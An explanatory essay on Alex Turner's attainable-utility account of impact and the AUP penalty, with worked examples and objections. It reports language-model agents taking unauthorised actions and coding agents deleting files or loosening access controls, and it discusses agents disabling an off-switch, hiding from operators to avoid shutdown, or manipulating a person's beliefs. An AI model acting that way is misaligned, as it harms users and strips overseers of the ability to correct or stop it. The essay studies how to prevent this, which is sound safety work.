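# Why impact defined as change in attainable utility depends on the agent

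## Impact as a change in what an agent can achieve

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI system's behaviour changes things, so that designers can have the system do its job while keeping the score low. Such a rule requires a definition of what makes a change big or small. In 2018 Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, proposed that an event's impact on an agent is how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve its goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program. On this view, a burst pipe has a large impact on a family because of what they can no longer do in their flooded kitchen, and the amount of water matters only insofar as it limits what they can do.

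### Why researchers wanted low-impact AI

Designers often tell an AI system what to do with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about. Training then pushes the system towards behaviour that earns a high total. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that rewarding a machine for making a widget is easy, but listing and penalising every bad thing it might do along the way is hopeless, because each action has so many effects. A reward for widgets gives no weight to paint on the floor or to the worker beside the conveyor belt, so a system that maximises it will spill the paint or injure the worker if that makes a widget slightly faster.

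Language models that act through software tools now show a mild, everyday version of this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 2,211 runs of 11 leading models on email, calendar and ticketing tasks. The models took unauthorised actions, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of all runs and 38.8% of those with ambiguous requests. Models with similar completion rates differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they did this, so completion rates alone would have hidden most of the problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent's program works but the agent has also deleted unrelated files or loosened access controls, which users may never check for once they see working code.

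The theoretical worry concerns much more capable systems. According to a result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a stand-in for what people want will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify that stand-in in astronomical detail. The same kind of agent can do useful work from a modest specification if its capabilities are limited enough. Impact measures take a related approach and aim to limit how much an agent changes the world, while leaving its capabilities otherwise unrestricted.

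*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes specification as a game played over many rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers see what went wrong and correct the function, and the agent optimises the new one. This works reasonably well as long as mistakes are reversible. If a factory robot wrecks an expensive machine in the first round, even a perfect reward function in the second won't repair it. An agent that keeps its impact small preserves the designers' ability to correct its mistakes.

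In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner separated a practical aim for the approach (robots that don't break things) from an ambitious one (very powerful AI that does something fairly good without changing the world much). He had become less hopeful about the ambitious one. Even if engineers could reliably limit an AI's impact, competing firms would each have a reason to raise the limit a little further, and he expected one of them to raise it too far. This is an objection to relying on such a limit, and it leaves open whether the approach correctly identifies what impact is.

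### Rewards, values and attainable utility

The definition uses standard concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The agent receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions.

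Two quantities follow. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can be expected to collect starting from state $s$. The action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ first and behaves optimally from then on. Each determines the other:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s')\big], \qquad V^*_R(s) = \max_a Q^*_R(s,a),$$

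where $s'$ is the state that comes next and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance.

Suppose a robot is in a house with three rooms in a row: a hall, a kitchen and a study. At each step it can stay put or move to an adjoining room. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the study and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it starts in the study, it can stay there forever and get a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it starts in the kitchen, it gets nothing on the first step, when it moves to the study, so the kitchen's value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The hall is one step further away, so its value is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. For a robot in the kitchen, the action "go to the study" has a $Q^*$ of 9, and "stay here for one step" has a $Q^*$ of 8.1 because it delays the reward by a step.

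Attainable utility is $V^*_R(s)$ for a given goal $R$: how well the agent could do at that goal from where it now stands. It differs from how well the agent has done so far. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's 2018 post, compares the difference to that between the dollars someone has and the additional dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally. The robot in the kitchen has earned nothing and has an attainable utility of 9. (The post used a slightly different formula, the best expected total over a fixed number of future steps. Turner and his co-authors switched to the discounted version a year later.)

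$V^*$ also assumes that the agent finds the best policy available to it. Real agents often don't, so their attainable utility has to mean what they could achieve by acting as well as they can.

### The proposal

The argument in the 2018 post is short. One might define a bad impact as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals. Strike out "bad", and what remains is that impact is a change in our ability to achieve our goals. In the notation above,

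$$\text{impact of an event} = V^*_R(\text{with the event}) - V^*_R(\text{without it}).$$

Suppose the lock on the door between the kitchen and the study jams while the robot is in the kitchen. The only other route goes through the garden and takes four moves in either direction. The robot's attainable utility falls from 9 to $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$, so the jammed lock has an impact on it of about −2.44, even though only a few grams of metal have moved.

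Turner intended impact to include gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. Making one paperclip is a very small loss, while turning the planet into paperclips is a large one because it uses up energy the agent can never recover. An agent that develops a powerful, widely applicable optimisation algorithm becomes better able to achieve almost every goal. Turner counts this as high impact too, far higher than a narrow improvement to the method for the task at hand.

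*Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of illustrated posts published the next year under Turner's screen name, makes a fuller case for the definition. It starts from the question of why some things seem like really big deals to us and works towards the answer through examples. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are running late, while other people hardly care. The same post gives the example of people who grew up expecting the sun to explode. Discovering that it won't would be momentous for them but would have no impact on everyone else, who already assumed it. So impact involves a comparison that depends on what one was expecting.

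Readers objected in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post that gives the series' answer. One argued that hearing a passenger's destination must have an impact on a taxi driver, since it changes everything about the next half hour's driving. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but can get what he wants just as well as before, and so is not affected in the relevant sense. Another commenter imagined an alien planet, forever out of reach, whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by one's own moral standards. The commenter thought its destruction would still feel like a big deal, though it would change nothing one could achieve. Turner did not share the feeling. Both sides had little evidence beyond introspection, which is a weakness if the theory is supposed to describe how people in general feel.

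A third commenter could not see how to state the claim without making it a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but replied that almost all earlier writing on impact had started from broken vases and altered world states instead. This defence seems fair, if limited. A definition can be obvious once stated and still redirect a field, and this one has consequences in numerical examples that are far from obvious.

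The earlier, state-based measures score an action by how far it moves the world from a baseline state, regardless of who lives there. In the general form given in *Be Considerate* (2021), the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}, s'_{t+1})$, where $d$ measures the difference between the actual state and the baseline state, and $\beta$ is the weight on that difference.

### Theory, method and the direction of impact

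Turner's first post separates an account of what impact is from a formal attempt to build a safe AI on that account, though discussions of this work often conflate the two. Attainable utility theory, the account of impact, claims that things matter to agents because they change attainable utility, and it should be tested against cases like the taxi driver. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a training method that penalises an AI for changing its own attainable utility for a chosen set of goals. It should be tested by checking whether AIs trained this way avoid doing damage. The method could be useless even if the theory is right, for example because the designers chose the wrong set of goals. Someone who thinks the theory is wrong about human feelings could still find that the method works well in practice.

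Impact *on* an agent also differs from impact *by* an agent. Suppose a woman comes home to find that a storm has flooded her cellar and her household robot has smashed a cup. The impact on her includes both, and is naturally measured against the house as she expected to find it. The robot's impact on her is only the smashed cup. To isolate it, we compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, in which case the cellar would still have flooded. Turner's thought experiments mostly concern impact on someone, but a safety method has to deal with impact by the AI, so it needs a way to exclude changes the AI didn't cause.

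### The AUP penalty

What designers would ideally penalise is the change an AI makes to human attainable utility. Nobody knows how to write that down, so AUP uses the AI's own abilities as a substitute. The designers supply a main reward function $R$ for the task and a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the AI is never asked to pursue and which can even be random. They also designate one action, written $\varnothing$, as doing nothing. Turner and colleagues then define the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

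$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

and train the agent on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Dividing by the scale, for instance the sum of the $Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards.

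The robot is back in the kitchen, the lock works again, and its task is still to reach the study. It now has one auxiliary goal, which pays 1 for every step spent in the hall. If it does nothing this step, its action value for the hall is 8.1. If it walks through to the study, the hall is one room further away and the value is 7.29, a penalty of 0.81. If it goes through and slams the door, jamming the lock, it would have to return through the garden, so the value drops to about 5.31 and the penalty rises to 2.79. Divided by 8.1, the two penalties are 0.10 and 0.34. Both actions get the robot to the study at the same moment, so under the AUP reward it shuts the door gently, even though it has no goal about doors.

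*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives some mathematical support for using goals the AI doesn't have. It proves that an agent cannot change its ability to maximise one utility function without changing its ability to maximise at least one other. But the proof concerns the set of all computable utility functions, and a short list of auxiliary goals may leave out the one that would have registered the change.

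Because the penalty uses absolute values, it counts gains in ability as much as losses. Penalizing gains matters when an agent expects its operators to switch it off. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so hiding from the operators would raise its action values compared with doing nothing. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could hide without being penalized.

Turner and colleagues compare acting now with doing nothing now at each step. They call this baseline stepwise inaction, and "inaction baseline" refers to it from here on. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalize the agent for every change in the world, even the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted would give it a reason to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from the rubbish could collect the reward and then throw the vase away,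 restoring the world to what it would have been without the robot's actions. The baseline is only a point to measure from. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature does not use it as a standard of how well an agent ought to perform.

The stepwise comparison has gaps. In an example from Turner and his colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. If it disables the switch on the first step, a comparison with one idle step gives a penalty of only 1, because after idling once the agent could still disable the switch on the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250, at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used in their experiments. Their remedy is to compare acting once and then idling for several steps with idling throughout. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a second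 gap with Turner, using a case from work by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens the front door of a house on its way out, and the wind will wreck the rooms unless it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing means letting the wind in, so closing the door counts as a change and incurs a penalty. Turner said he did not yet know a clean way to fix this while keeping the benefits of the stepwise comparison.

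### Whose attainable utility?

All of these formulas take a maximum over actions or policies, so their values depend on what some agent is able to do. The −2.44 for the jammed lock depended on the robot as well as the lock. The robot could cross the garden but could not pick locks, it was standing in the kitchen and knew the way round, and its goal was to be in the study. The usual notation $V^*_R(s)$ shows the goal and the state but omits the agent. The omission is easy to overlook in AUP because the agent there is always the AI itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options". The full notation would be $V^*_{A,R}(s)$, where $A$ is the agent, and the size of the jammed lock's impact is undefined until $A$ is specified.

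## What attainable utility depends on besides the event

According to Turner, how an event changes an agent's attainable utility depends on the agent's capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge. Most events also change attainable utility for many goals at once. Settlers choosing a place to build ask whether the water is drinkable, the soil is fertile and the hills hold anything they could trade. Each question is roughly about how well they could achieve a different goal if they lived there. The attainable utility landscape is Turner's term for the full set of attainable utilities, one for each goal an agent might have. Farming the land can raise attainable utility for one goal, while the runoff spoils the drinking water and lowers it for another.

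### Capability

If the ocean rises over a forest, a deer can no longer survive there, but a fish now can. Both animals have the same goal, staying alive, and the place is the same, but their bodies differ, and only the fish can breathe underwater. The flood's impact on survival in the forest is negative for the deer and positive for the fish, so we can't say whether it was good or bad without specifying the animal.

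An agent's capabilities include its tools. Suppose two neighboring groups of settlers learn that the hills are full of ore, too deep for hand tools. The group with drills is now much better off, while the group with picks gains nothing for now. The second group's attainable utility may still rise a little, because its best plan might be to acquire drills first. If the drills are ten years away and the discount factor is 0.9 per year, the ore is worth about 35% of what it would be worth to that group if they could mine it today.

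Attainable utility depends as much on an agent's ability to find good plans as on its tools. In a talk published under the screen name TurnTrout, Turner imagines someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some bizarre series of twitches that the person could physically perform and that would incapacitate every soldier who saw it. The optimal value $V^*$ assumes the person follows the best possible policy, so it absurdly rates their position as strong. Turner's solution is to treat the person as an algorithm that takes in a history of observations and a goal, and returns a plan. A human-level algorithm would not come up with the twitches, so they don't count as attainable.

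Ben Pace, who was in the audience, thought a lot depended on the word "attainable" and did not see how to define which plans a human can find. Turner suggested limiting how much the algorithm has observed, or stopping its search after a certain time, but admitted he had no clean answer. The choice of limit hardly matters for the soldiers, because no plausible limit would let a person discover the twitches. It matters more for plans that someone might find with an extra week of thought, because the limit then partly determines the person's attainable utility, and nobody has shown how to choose it.

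### Goals

Turner's main example of a difference in goals is the Pebblehoarders, robots adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters. They live on the planet Pebblia and care only about collections of pebbles. When all their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless, this is about as bad for a Pebblehoarder called XYZ as the destruction of the Earth would be for us. A human visitor standing next to XYZ sees the same blocks but has lost nothing, except perhaps good relations between humans and the Pebblehoarders.

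Smaller differences in goals matter too. If the disaster strikes only one colony, it will badly affect a Pebblehoarder elsewhere who values the total number of pebble collections, but not its neighbour who values only its own collection.

In the reverse case, humans are being tortured on Iniron, a planet far from Earth. We feel drawn to help them, but XYZ would not care even if it were on Iniron, because no pebbles are at stake.

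### Vantage point

An agent's vantage point is its position in time and space. Turner illustrates this with a cartoon in which the sun goes supernova (which it can't actually do). The explosion ruins almost every plan for anyone on Earth, while an alien on a distant planet just sees a bright star in the sky. If the alien had been visiting Earth that day, with the same body and the same wishes, it would have died.

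Kaj Sotala gave a less violent example in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). If a large pile of money is fifty steps away, it matters little to you whether it is in front of you or behind you, because you can walk over and pick it up. If someone moves it to the moon, you have lost it. If they then move it to the star system Alpha Centauri, you lose nothing more, although the second journey is about a hundred million times as long as the first.

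A distant disaster leaves an agent's attainable utility unchanged only when the agent's goal concerns only what happens nearby. The sleeping alien is unaffected because it wants to stay alive and its own planet is unharmed. The people on Iniron may be just as far away from us, but a disaster that harms them lowers our attainable utility if our goals include their welfare.

### Knowledge

XYZ can recover by breaking the obsidian into small stones. Turner notes that the loss feels complete only if XYZ doesn't know it can make more pebbles. If two Pebblehoarders were among the same blocks and only one knew this, that one would face a few weeks of hard work, while to the other the universe would seem to hold nothing of value. Telling the other about hammers would have a very large impact on it, even though the blocks would be unchanged.

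*Attainable Utility Theory* connects this to how impact feels. Turner claims that an event feels like a big deal when it makes us revise our estimate of our own prospects. Readers are asked to imagine that their only goal is to reach a grey tile in a maze, and then that they can no longer reach it. Turner says this feels like a setback only once you understand the maze well enough to realise what has happened. One reader replied that you must also have believed beforehand that you could reach the tile. Turner conceded the point, explaining that the rules of the maze did allow it but the post had left them out.

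An agent's beliefs affect which plan it will adopt, and therefore how well it can actually do. They also affect how well it thinks it can do, and the two can differ. In a reply on the world-state post, TurnTrout describes someone who is about to drive off a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. Their estimate of their prospects is high, and it will drop when they notice the cliff. An AI that tried to keep that estimate from falling would have a reason to distract them. A safety method therefore can't simply protect what people believe about their prospects, even if changes in those beliefs are what people feel as impact.

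The AI's own knowledge matters as well. The standard AUP penalty assumes that the AI knows what state the world is in. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), extends the method to an AI that has only probabilities over possible states. There are $k$ auxiliary scores $u^{(i)}$, each of which gives a state a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b_\varnothing}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|,$$

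where $b'$ is what the AI believes about the state of the world after its action, and $b_\varnothing$ is what it would believe after doing nothing. One of the scores can be whether the AI's off-switch works. Suppose this is the only score, the switch works now, and the AI is considering whether to cut a cable. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the cable feeds the switch, the predicted penalty for cutting is 0.5. If it has traced the cable to a lamp, the penalty is 0. The cable and the cut are the same in both cases.

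### All four in one formula

Turner's picture of an agent as an algorithm gives us a way to write the four factors down together. Let $A$ stand for the agent's capabilities, which include both the actions its body allows and its method of choosing among them. Let $R$ be its goal, $s$ its situation and $h$ everything it has observed. From $R$ and $h$ the agent works out a policy, $A(R,h)$, the best it can come up with. Then

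$$\mathrm{AU}(A,R,s,h) = V_R^{A(R,h)}(s),$$

where $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted reward that the policy $\pi$ can be expected to collect starting from $s$. For an agent that knows everything relevant and always finds the best policy, this is the familiar $V^*_R(s)$. An event can change the situation, what the agent has observed, or both, and some events, such as a broken leg, also change its capabilities.

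The robot in the kitchen had to go round through the garden when the study door jammed. To show how much each factor matters, the table changes one thing about the robot at a time and keeps the lock the same.

| Robot | AU before | AU after | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 6.56 | −2.44 |
| Capability: too wide for the garden gate | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Goal: to be in the hall | 9 | 9 | 0 |
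| Vantage point: already in the study | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Knowledge: unaware of the garden route, and not looking for one | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The robot that is too wide and the robot that doesn't know the way lose the same amount of attainable utility, for different reasons. With a map, the second robot's attainable utility returns from 0 to 6.56, while the first robot's stays at 0.

The formula assumes that we can swap one goal for another without changing the rest of the agent. Daniel Filan questioned this after Turner's talk. A program that has learned to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but there is no obvious way to insert a different goal and see how well the program would do. Turner agreed that people's goals might not be literally separable from the rest of them either, but defended the separation as a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean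 by power. That seems reasonable for a thought experiment, but the difficulty of swapping goals would be a serious obstacle for anyone who wanted to measure a trained system's attainable utility for goals it was never trained on.

### Value impact and objective impact

Turner divides impact into value impact, which matters to agents with goals like yours, and objective impact, which matters to agents with almost any goal. If you get a promotion, you may care about the new position itself (value impact), and the extra pay will help with nearly anything you might want to do (objective impact). Both kinds can benefit the same person at once, as in another of Turner's examples, where a woman gets a raise on the same day that a man tells her he likes her.

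A meteor striking the Earth shows how the division works. It is a disaster for a human on Earth and also for XYZ, if XYZ happens to be visiting, since a dead robot can't hoard pebbles. That is objective impact. A human who is safely on Pebblia at the time has still lost nearly everyone they care about, which is value impact. XYZ at home on Pebblia has lost nothing. (One reader pointed out that the meteor might destroy some pebbles, or make new ones, so a Pebblehoarder who values pebbles everywhere might take an interest after all.)

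"Objective" here means general across goals, and Turner is explicit that whether an objective impact affects you still depends on where and when you are. Finding $100 is good for an agent in that place at that time, whatever the agent wants, but it makes the rest of the universe no richer. An event has objective impact on an agent if it changes $\mathrm{AU}(A,R,s,h)$ for almost every $R$, so we still have to specify $A$, $s$ and $h$. The flood is objectively terrible for the deer, since a drowned deer can achieve almost nothing, but not for the fish. Banknotes on the pavement would help a passer-by with almost any goal, but only if the passer-by sees them.

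The definition needs the word "almost" because there are exceptions even for a single agent in a single place. An agent that considers all outcomes equally good can't gain or lose from anything. Someone left on the moon without equipment would do badly at nearly every goal, including living on the moon, but would do very well if their goal were to die as quickly as possible. Turner sets such goals aside as rare and contrived.

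### Cases in between

One reader objected that cash, Turner's example of something valuable to agents in general, would be useless on Pebblia if the economy there ran on exchanging pebbles for pebbles. Turner agreed that resources matter because of the future possibilities they open up, and that this depends heavily on context. The division still holds because objective impact depends on an agent's vantage point, which includes whether it lives among people who accept dollars. An impact can therefore be objective without being the same everywhere.

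Another reader imagined having to choose between hosting a meetup and going on a long bike ride, and then losing one option to a pandemic. The reader considered this a purely personal loss with no objective impact. Turner disagreed, because being confined makes almost any goal harder to achieve. A person may also suffer a narrower loss, such as being unable to see their family.

Filan's example was his own admission to a PhD programme at UC Berkeley, which had felt like a big deal. It helped him with his own goals of learning more about AI alignment and spending time with friends in the Bay Area, though he had to do some work to get these benefits. He did not value being a student there for its own sake, and although the university paid him, admission was not simply something that would help anyone with any goal. His simplified version was a non-transferable $100 voucher for GameStop, a video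 game shop.

These cases show that the division is not between ends and means. The voucher is purely a means, like cash, but it mostly helps people who want what the shop sells, so its impact is mainly value impact. If the shop changed its rules so that the holder could sell the voucher for $90, it would be almost as widely useful as cash, and receiving it would have mostly objective impact. If the holder could sell it for only $20, its impact would be somewhere in between.

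This makes it harder to separate the two kinds of impact. A reader complained that Turner had given no general way to tell them apart, and Turner took this to be a question about events that matter to, say, 50% or 10% of all agents. He declined to draw a line, arguing that any natural event affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, and that affecting a percentage in between would take an artificial rule, such as shutting down every agent whose goal, written out in code, starts with a 0.

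The reply is convincing for meteors and for pebbles turning to obsidian. It works less well for Filan's PhD place, because the percentage depends on how large an effect has to be before it counts. The stipend would help a little with almost any goal, while the place as a whole would help a great deal with a few, so nearly all goals are affected if any effect counts, but very few if only large effects do. The percentage also depends on how much weight each possible goal gets, which anyone who measures power by averaging over goals also has to choose. Neither choice affects the total impact on Filan, which is the change in his attainable utility for the goals he has. Both matter to anyone who wants to infer from one agent's losses what an agent with different goals has lost, since that inference depends on the loss being general across goals.

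## Why the same event affects weak and strong agents differently

Attainable utility depends on an agent's capability, so two agents with the same goal and in the same place can lose different amounts of it from the same event. The weaker agent often loses more, but a very weak agent may lose nothing, and sometimes the strongest agent loses the most.

### A collapsed bridge

Four agents are on the bank of a river, and each wants to be on the other side. An agent gets a reward of 1 for every step from its arrival onward, and the discount factor is 0.9, so if the far bank is $d$ steps away, its attainable utility is $10 \times 0.9^d$. One footbridge is nearby and another is a long way upstream. The walker can cross by the nearby footbridge in 2 steps. The swimmer can do everything the walker can and can also swim across in 3 steps. The flyer can do everything the swimmer can and can also fly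 across in 1 step. The fourth agent can't move. Then the nearby footbridge collapses while nobody is on it.

| Agent | Steps before | Steps after | AU before | AU after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | never arrives | never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker | 2 | 12 | 8.10 | 2.82 | 5.28 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 3 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| Flyer | 1 | 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

The loss rises from 0 for the weakest agent to 5.28 and then falls back to 0 for the strongest. Its size depends on whether the agent could use what the event destroys and how good a substitute it has. The immobile agent loses nothing because it could not use the bridge. The walker loses 5.28 because the bridge was its only quick route, and it would lose the whole 8.10 without the second bridge upstream. The swimmer loses a little because its substitute is slightly slower than the bridge. The flyer loses nothing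 because its substitute is faster.

Attainable utility rises or stays level from one row to the next, both before and after the collapse, because an agent that always picks the best plan can ignore any extra actions that don't help it. The loss is the difference between the two AU columns, and it can rise or fall from row to row, depending on how much each new ability is worth with the bridge and without it.

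| Ability added | Worth with the bridge | Worth without it | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.10 | 2.82 | +5.28 |
| Swimming | 0 | 4.47 | −4.47 |
| Flying | 0.90 | 1.71 | −0.81 |

Walking is worth more while the bridge stands, so an agent that can walk has more to lose from the collapse. Swimming adds nothing while the bridge stands and a great deal once it is gone, much like insurance. An ability makes an agent more vulnerable to an event if it works together with what the event destroys, and less vulnerable if it can replace it. (The four agents share a goal and a scale of reward. Without that, it would be much less clear that the walker has lost more than the swimmer.)

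The same rise and fall appears when the agents have the same kind of body and differ only in speed. A walker at half the normal speed needs 4 steps before the collapse and 24 after it, and loses 5.76, slightly more than the normal walker. A walker at a tenth of the normal speed needs 20 steps before and 120 after, but loses only 1.22, because the far bank already took so long to reach that the walker had little to lose. A walker at twice the normal speed loses 3.69, and the loss approaches zero as speed increases. The loss is largest at about 0.6 of the normal speed, where the walker is fast enough to benefit a lot from the bridge but too slow to benefit much from the detour.

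The strongest agent loses most when an event destroys something that only it can use and that it can't replace. Suppose three agents want metal, and the nearest source is a deposit of deep ore 2 steps away. One agent can't move, one has a pick that can't reach the ore, and one has a drill. If an earthquake destroys the deposit, the first two lose nothing and the agent with the drill loses 8.10. A fourth agent that could also extract the metal from seawater in 3 steps would lose only 0.81, and the pattern would then match the bridge example. So whether loss keeps rising with strength can depend on how strong the strongest agent in the comparison is.

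Gains depend on the agent in the same way. Repairing the footbridge would be worth 5.28 to the walker and nothing to the flyer. In the AXRP interview, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could take an extra step to add that spot. This upgrade is worthless for most goals about where to be, because the person can already go straight there, but it matters enormously for the goal of being in that spot.

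### Better planning with the same body

An agent can also be stronger because it finds better plans using the same actions. Suppose three walkers have equally good legs and the same map, but search different numbers of steps ahead. The one that looks 1 step ahead doesn't discover that the bridge leads to a reward, so it stays where it is and loses nothing when the bridge collapses. The one that looks 5 steps ahead uses the bridge, but after the collapse it can't find the 12-step detour, so it loses all 8.10. The one that looks 15 steps ahead finds the detour and loses 5.28. The loss again rises and then falls as the agent gets stronger.

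Now suppose there is driftwood on the bank. The three walkers consider only where to put their feet, while a fourth thinks of lashing the wood into a raft, gets across in 5 steps, and loses 2.20. The others could physically have built the same raft. Because $V^*$ assumes perfect planning, it gives all four walkers a loss of 2.20. This is far too low for the one that is now stranded, and too high for the one that was never going to cross.

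Adding actions never lowers attainable utility for an agent that plans perfectly, but it may for a real one. An agent with 3 possible actions at each step has 27 possible three-step plans. With 10 actions, it has 100 two-step plans and 1,000 three-step plans. If it only has time to examine 50 plans, it could check every three-step plan when it has 3 actions, but only half of the two-step plans when it has 10, so it might well do worse with more actions.

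### What an agent can undo

Turner wanted an impact measure to penalise changes in proportion to their size and also in proportion to how irreversible they are. *Towards a New Impact Measure* remarks that, on his definition, these turn out to be the same thing. The connection is easiest to see for losses. Suppose an event moves an agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the agent can restore $s$ in $k$ steps. It can then do everything it could have done before, only $k$ steps later. If rewards are never negative, it follows that

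$$V^*_R(s') \ge \gamma^k\, V^*_R(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{loss} \le (1-\gamma^k)\,V^*_R(s).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can undo an event in one step loses at most 10% of its attainable utility, whatever its goal. If undoing the event takes ten steps, the agent loses at most 65%, and if it can never undo the event, it may lose everything. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, loses at most about 1% when undoing the event takes ten steps.

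The number $k$ depends on who repairs the footbridge, so agents can lose different amounts from the same collapse. A builder who can rebuild it in one step crosses after 3 steps in total and loses 0.81, as much as the swimmer. A builder who needs five steps loses 3.32. For a walker who cannot build, the collapse is permanent.

A similar limit applies to gains. If the agent could have brought about an improvement by itself in $k$ steps, receiving it now adds at most a share $1-\gamma^k$ of the attainable utility the agent ends up with. For example, being handed a key adds little for someone who was about to fetch it, but may add a great deal for someone locked in a cell.

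An irreversible event can have little impact on an agent with a particular goal. The flyer can't rebuild the bridge, so the collapse is irreversible for it, yet it has lost no attainable utility. Irreversibility and impact are more closely linked if we consider all possible goals, as Turner did in 2018. If the flyer's goal had been for this particular bridge to remain standing, it would have lost all its attainable utility. Whenever an agent can't return to a state, its attainable utility has fallen for some possible goal that rewards being in that state.

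Even so, "the same thing" seems slightly too strong. Making a paperclip permanently uses up energy, yet Turner counts it as a tiny impact. It would be safer to say that the size of a loss depends on how much of its ability to act the agent loses, and for how long.

The idea that reversibility depends on ability has a long history in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of $\Theta \Delta^{cs}$*, begins by specifying a set of manipulations, such as moving a piston or connecting a gas to a source of heat. Two states are reversibly connected if those manipulations can take the system from one to the other and back with as little dissipation as we like. States that are reversibly connected under one set of manipulations may not be under another. Entropy, often described as a measure of disorder, is also relative to the chosen set, so a single physical system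 can have several entropies.

New techniques can reverse changes that once seemed permanent. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023) gives an example. The nineteenth-century physicist Josef Loschmidt suggested reversing the motion of every molecule in a gas, which would make the gas retrace its history. Nobody could do this at the time. In 1950 the spin echo experiment achieved something closely analogous by using a pulse to bring atomic nuclei back into step after they had drifted out of phase.

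Robertson and Prunkl also quote James Clerk Maxwell, who described a pattern similar to the one at the river. He wrote that energy seems to go to waste only to a being "in the intermediate stage", which can use some forms of energy but not others. Energy would not seem wasted to a being that could use none of it and so had none to waste, like the agent that can't move, or to one that could catch every molecule at the right moment, like the flyer.

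### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, proposed the Omni Test, which raises the question of what happens when an agent is strong enough to undo everything. Under this test, even if an AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe, a good impact measure should still give a high score to any strategy that we would intuitively call a large influence on the future.

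Turner defines perfect control as the ability to switch the universe from any configuration to any other while staying omnipotent throughout. An agent with this ability could flatten a city and restore it, inhabitants included, a moment later. Nothing it does changes what it can achieve afterwards. In the 2018 version, a utility function gives one score to a whole sequence of events, with no discount for delay. Turner reasons that because the agent can reverse every effect, the measured impact of its actions is exactly zero.

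Measures based on physical change have the opposite problem. Yudkowsky points out that a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly $4 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared, so if we count the particles an action affects, even a sneeze has an enormous impact. In both cases the measure gives every action about the same score, so we can't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

Surprisingly, the 2018 post reports that Turner's method passes the test. This is because of the way it scales the penalty. The designers give the agent a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the penalty for using this device serves as the unit of impact. They also choose a budget of $N$ units. The agent then ranks its plans by

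$$\text{utility of the plan} \;-\; \sum_{\text{actions}} \frac{\text{Penalty}}{N \times \text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

For an omnipotent agent, making a paperclip has no impact either, so the formula requires dividing zero by zero. Turner had already added a rule that if the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing gets a penalty of 1.01. Utilities in this version range from 0 to 1, so even a plan that leads to a perfect outcome scores at most $1 - 1.01 = -0.01$. Doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least 0, so the omnipotent agent does nothing.

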